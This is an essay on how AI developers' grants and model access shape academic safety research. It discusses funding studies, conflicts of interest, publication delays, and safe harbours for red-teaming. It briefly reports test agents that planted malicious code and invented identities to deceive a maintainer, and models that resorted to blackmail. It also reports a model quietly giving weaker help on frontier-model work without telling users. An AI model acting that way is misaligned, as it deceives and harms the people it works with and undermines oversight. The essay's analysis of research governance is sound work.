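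Even a government body can lack access to a model before its release. UK AISI has its own budget and describes its access to leading models as a priority arrangement. Yet Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Weeks earlier, the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs, and 17 of them involved the previous model, Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it.

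The evidence doesn't establish that Anthropic was punishing an awkward finding. The institute had deliberately switched off the company's cyber safeguards and connected the agents to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged failures in its security controls and the model's behaviour, paused some outside cyber tests while it tightened containment, and said it was working to widen access to Mythos 5.1. A company could have good security reasons for each of those steps, but the institute would still have had no test results to publish before the launch.

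Ordinary public access can also come with limits that affect research. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described in June a policy under which Anthropic's newest models would detect requests related to building frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible, but did not remove it. Under the original policy, a safety researcher who asked for help with training a model might have blamed their method for a failure that the limit had caused.

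Researchers who are refused access can download open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. Anthropic's fellows mostly use these and public interfaces. An economist who studies incentives may not need a model at all. For such researchers, a grant can influence the choice of topic more than access does. Developers' control over access most affects research that assesses a particular company's strongest system, because a result from another model cannot show whether that system is safe.

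## Whether AI safety research faces the same trade-off

AI developers can refuse to give a professor access to what the professor wants to study. Chip firms seldom had that power over the research they funded. This doesn't prove that AI developers have made safety research more near-term, narrower, worse for students or less independent. Most of the available measurements cover AI research in general, of which safety is a small part. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers at AI conferences, classed only 6.4 percent of the 2025 papers as safety research.

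### Near-term problems

When critics called the work of the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) near-term, they mostly meant that companies expected to use the results soon. In debates about AI, the word more often refers to when the harm would occur. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice today is a near-term problem, and a future system that escapes human control is a long-term one. A project can be near-term in one sense and long-term in the other. For example, a developer may adopt a new training method within months, even if the researchers who devised it were thinking of much more powerful systems.

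*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. The researchers collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and, with the help of a language model, classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses of AI. An institution with half of a paper's authors got credit for half a paper.

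| Subject | University papers (share of 3,578) | Company papers (share of 1,527) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Influence on behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| All high-risk subjects | 217 (6%) | 67 (4%) |

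Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of AI in everyday use. Universities did only a little better, according to the study's figures. If companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have published about 93 papers on these subjects instead of 67.

Companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did. Customers notice invented facts, so a developer whose model produces fewer of them has a better product to sell. Misinformation mostly harms people other than the customer, and universities gave it about three times as large a share of their papers as companies did. So companies may well prefer problems whose solutions they can use, as SRC's members did.

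But the study classifies papers by author, so a professor's paper counts as academic even if a developer paid for it. The figures therefore can't show how developers' money affects academic research. Keywords are also a crude guide, since only 26 percent of the medical papers were about safety.

Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of today's harms on commercial incentives, but also on a philosophy concerned with unlikely but catastrophic outcomes. They think this philosophy spread through the companies and eventually to university centres. If they are right about it, some researchers neglect today's harms out of conviction and would do so whoever paid them.

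There seem to be no figures for AI safety like SRC's estimates of how long each of its programmes would take to produce something usable. The nearest measurement is the age of the works that papers cite, and it covers AI in general. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) studied about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using the acknowledgements to identify their funders. From 2018 to 2022, the works cited by company-funded papers were on average 4.79 years old, compared with 4.92 years for papers with public or non-profit funding, a difference of less than seven weeks. That gives little reason to think company money shortened researchers' time horizons, and a paper that cites recent work can still have a distant goal.

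### Narrowing

The worry about narrowing began with AI research as a whole. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) measured how evenly papers in a large online archive were spread across topics and how much the topics differed. Variety rose sharply after 2012 but stopped rising from about 2017. In samples of 1,000 papers each, those involving companies were less varied than the rest. Companies concentrated on deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on a lot of data, and did less work on health or on AI's effects on society.

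These results are now mainly of historical interest. Deep learning later produced today's leading models, so many researchers probably chose it because it worked. The comparison cannot separate the effect of that success from the influence of company money.

Gnewuch and Ruas had direct information about funding and found only small differences between the groups. Ten fields received 77 percent of the citations in company-funded papers, compared with 75 percent in papers with public or non-profit funding and 72 percent in papers that acknowledged no funding. Papers in all three groups cited their own group more than average, and this tendency was weakest in company-funded papers. Gnewuch and Ruas nevertheless call company-funded research increasingly insular because of it.

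*Whose Safety?* counted 34 AI safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Papers on AI ethics, which covers present harms such as social bias, rose from 318 to 1,213 and kept a fairly steady share of the total, so safety overtook ethics without displacing it. If these were the only two topics, the effective number of topics would have risen from about 1.2 to 2. The growth of safety therefore made this part of AI research more balanced.

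The results are less encouraging at the level of individual topics. At the four machine-learning conferences in the study, only 30 of 3,307 safety and ethics papers focused on race. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found that safety and ethics also form largely separate networks, with about 83 percent of the connections among 6,442 papers staying within one field. A question that belongs to both fields, such as whether a safeguard wrongly refuses harmless requests from some groups more often than from others, may get little attention in either.

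Counting papers by topic does not show whether developers' grants caused any of this. The growth of safety research could equally be due to philanthropic funding or the arrival of powerful chatbots. Finding out would require a study that links each safety paper to its funders and to its authors' earlier research, and none appears to exist.

### Training

Most of the evidence on training concerns where AI graduates go. The share of AI PhD graduates from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to almost 70 percent in 2020. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued in the journal Science that industry was taking the lead in basic AI research. Thompson feared that academics would "get priced out", according to MIT's Sloan School of Management.

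The flow towards industry has since levelled off. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says that the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose 22 percent between 2022 and 2024, with all of the growth going to academia. It also says that industry's share was flat. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a flat share of a growing total would mean more graduates going to industry too. On either reading, industry's share did not grow.

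*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a study of publication records forthcoming in the journal AI and Society, finds that young, highly cited scholars are the most likely to move to companies, and that their later papers tend to be less novel and less influential. Part of that decline might have happened anyway, since researchers often do less remarkable work after the height of their success. Companies may also keep some of the best results unpublished.

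None of this evidence distinguishes safety students from other AI students. Anthropic has hired many of its past fellows, but a fellowship is a much smaller commitment than a doctoral thesis, and the fellows may have applied because they wanted that kind of job. A fair test would compare how freely safety students with developer funding and similar students with public funding chose their topics and published their results.

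Some funders already support university training because they suspect that universities are the better place to learn this work. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with experts on research that involves human participants. One of them, a policy manager at a non-profit research organisation, funds fellowships for university students because the manager believes universities offer ethical oversight and neutral research.

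### Independence

The best-known figures on professors' ties to technology companies are several years old. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) examined computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 percent) had received grants or awards from a large technology company. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58 percent) had.

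Among all the professors who worked on AI, the share was also 58 percent (48 of 83). Companies were paying AI researchers in general, and these figures give no sign that they singled out the ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla argued that repeated contact with a funder's views can affect researchers even if the funder doesn't intend it. They did not claim that companies intended to influence anyone.

Company links have become more common in at least one large branch of AI, language processing. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, analysed 58,687 papers in the field. Almost 28 percent had at least one author with a company affiliation, and by 2024 it was more than one in three. Fewer than 3 percent had only company authors, so most of the company-linked papers also had academic affiliations. They count every company affiliation as a conflict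 of interest but take no position on whether it does harm. They were surprised that the field's main association did not require authors to declare such conflicts, and proposed a checkbox for doing so.

Undeclared ties matter most when researchers advise governments. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article on how to regulate AI in which five of the 17 authors, including an AI vice-president at Meta, had undisclosed links to companies. O'Connor and Callender's *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026) explains their open letter asking philosophy journals to require disclosure, now that ties between philosophers and makers of AI products are common.

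Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a paper, but it doesn't help a professor whose contract lets a sponsor delay publication. A large survey measured how often companies had that right at US research centres in 1990. No comparable survey of AI developers' agreements appears to exist, so outsiders have to judge from individual examples, such as the terms Anthropic published for its data pilot.

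### When the sponsor's own product is the subject

The comparison with SRC works well for research that developers can use, such as a better training method, but less well for research whose findings could hurt the sponsor. Academic research could hurt a chip maker too, for instance if a professor found a security hole in its latest processor. But SRC funded only precompetitive research, which largely kept individual members' products off its agenda. AI safety researchers often need to study a particular company's product.

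Social media research provides the closest test of what happens then. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals for recent funding, joint work or employment that connected an author to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found such a tie for 49 percent of the papers, but only 20 percent disclosed one anywhere in the text.

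They then grouped the papers by what each one cited. Company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, and sparse in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. Research on sharing tends to draw attention to users' behaviour, while research on platform dynamics is more likely to find fault with a company's product.

This could be because companies prefer not to support research on their own products, but there are other explanations. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether company ties changed scientists' interests or companies picked scientists whose interests already suited them. Experiments on users may also need a company's cooperation more often than studies of network structure do.

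A company can also influence the standard of proof. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies of Meta's platforms. In one, Meta's own researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being and accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that if there were no real effect, chance would produce a result at least as strong less than 10 percent of the time. In the other, Meta researchers working with academics found 2.6 percent fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform. The p-value was 0.015, but a correction for running many tests raised it to 0.076, and the team did not count the result as significant, although it would have met the first study's standard.

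The contrast shows how a company could end up applying lenient tests to good news and strict ones to bad news without anyone falsifying data. It doesn't prove manipulation, because correcting for multiple tests is good practice and the studies came from different projects.

### Two proposals to the same developer

Suppose two professors, C and D, each ask an AI developer for $300,000. C has an idea for training models to admit when they have failed at a task. D wants to measure how often disguised requests for help with cyberattacks get past the developer's safeguard.

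D needs a large test. If the safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, 100 attempts will probably reveal nothing. Even with no failures, D would need about 3,000 attempts to be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate was below one in 1,000, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The developer's monitoring software might well treat 3,000 such requests as an attack.

C's proposal resembles an ordinary SRC project. The developer can use the method if it works and loses only the grant if it doesn't. D's project could make the developer look good or bad. Suppose the developer thinks the safeguard is equally likely to prove strong or weak. Proof that it is strong would be worth $1 million in customers' trust. Learning that it is weak would be worth $3 million, because the developer could repair it before criminals noticed. But publishing the weakness immediately would cost the developer $5 million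 in lost business and new attacks, while publishing it after the repair would cost $1 million.

| Terms of publication | If the safeguard is strong | If it is weak | Average value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| D publishes immediately | $1 million | −$2 million | −$0.5 million |
| D publishes after the repair | $1 million | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| The developer decides after seeing the result | $1 million | $3 million | $2 million |

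The developer in this example wants to know the answer, but objects to D because of who else would find out and when. With a fixed delay before publication, such as the 60 to 90 days in SRC's terms, the company should support a project it should otherwise refuse. A veto over publication would be better for the company than a delay, but only as long as customers believed the good news it chose to release. If they gave it no credit for results it controlled, the veto would be worth $1.5 million, the same as the delay. Vehicle makers have a similar reason to let the Health Effects Institute choose which studies to run.

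The trade-off is hardest when nobody knows how to repair a weakness. The developer then gains little from learning about it, and delaying publication does not make it less harmful. This is when a developer has the most reason to avoid D's study, even though the public may most need the result.

In a consortium of five AI developers, four might be happy to vote for testing the fifth's safeguard. If the consortium aimed for consensus, as SRC does, the fifth would have an informal veto. The members could instead agree to test everyone's safeguards, so that none of them faced embarrassment alone. But a strict rule of funding only precompetitive research would still exclude D's proposal, because it concerns a particular company's product. A consortium with that rule would fund C and leave D to find another sponsor.

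### What developers can say in reply

Developers do publish some results that reflect badly on them. Anthropic funded the study in which models from several companies, including its own, sometimes resorted to blackmail. Strauss and colleagues credit the company with research on sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear, and cite its report that criminals had used its model Claude to commit recruitment fraud and develop malware.

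Published studies don't show how much research remains unpublished. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues encountered this problem with Facebook, whose employees had published evidence that one of its measures reduced hate speech. The critics knew of no published Facebook study of a measure that had failed, though they assumed the company had tried several. People outside an AI developer can't easily tell what share of its safety tests it publishes. A public register that listed each test before it began would help, although a company could still run the test privately first and register it only if it liked the result.

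Developers can also fairly object that outsiders without access may study the wrong system. Strauss and colleagues point out that a company's own chatbot may have safeguards that are missing when other software firms connect to the same model. If D tested the model through that connection, D might learn little about how well ordinary users are protected. The public model an outsider tests may also be much weaker than the one the company uses internally.

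Yet access on a company's terms can also mislead researchers. Those in a data-sharing programme with Meta waited almost two years for their data. They had produced several papers before it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate. D would therefore need both the developer's help and a way to check what the developer supplied.

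The remaining reply is that professors have alternatives to company grants, which is clearly true. In Gnewuch and Ruas's sample, public and non-profit organisations supported about 51 percent of AI papers from 2018 to 2022, and companies about 10 percent. These figures understate the companies' part because they leave out free computing and access to models. Three philanthropic foundations funded the study by Strauss and colleagues, which strongly criticises the companies.

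C could take the training method to one of those funders and test it on an open model. Those funders could also give D money, but not permission to attack the developer's safeguard 3,000 times. SRC's critics described a trade-off in which a professor accepts a sponsor's topic to get the sponsor's money. That trade-off therefore describes D's problem poorly.

### Protection for outside evaluators

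Several researchers have proposed a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research that meets certain conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the same idea, adds that researchers may also fear hurting their chances of a job at the companies they test.

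In February 2025 no major developer offered outside researchers comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, released standard text that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith testing of AI systems and offer testers legal protection.

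HackerOne's new text builds on the US Justice Department's decision four years earlier to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. The text also covers research on AI safety and unintended behaviour. A company can still sue a researcher or close an account when prosecutors decline to bring charges, so a promise from the company itself is worth having. But D would benefit only if the developer of this safeguard adopted the text.

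Developers have some good reasons for caution. An attacker can claim to be a researcher, and a test can do damage, as the UK AI Security Institute's trouble with Anthropic's agents showed. A safe harbour could require researchers to register in advance, keep their tests contained, and report weaknesses privately before publishing. Those conditions would not be much of a burden for D, who only needs to record whether the model answers.

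So far, developers have been more willing to give access to researchers they choose, as Anthropic did in its data pilot, than to protect anyone who meets a published standard. Strauss and colleagues propose a broader system for high-risk uses of AI, in which developers would supply records of how their systems behave in use, with protections for users' privacy. Verified academics could study limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. D could then look for the safeguard's failures in real use as well as in a simulated attack.

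The proposal includes legal protection for companies as well as researchers. Detailed records can reveal bias or manipulation, and the people harmed could use them in court. Without some protection, a developer that shared its records honestly might be worse off than one that had kept none.
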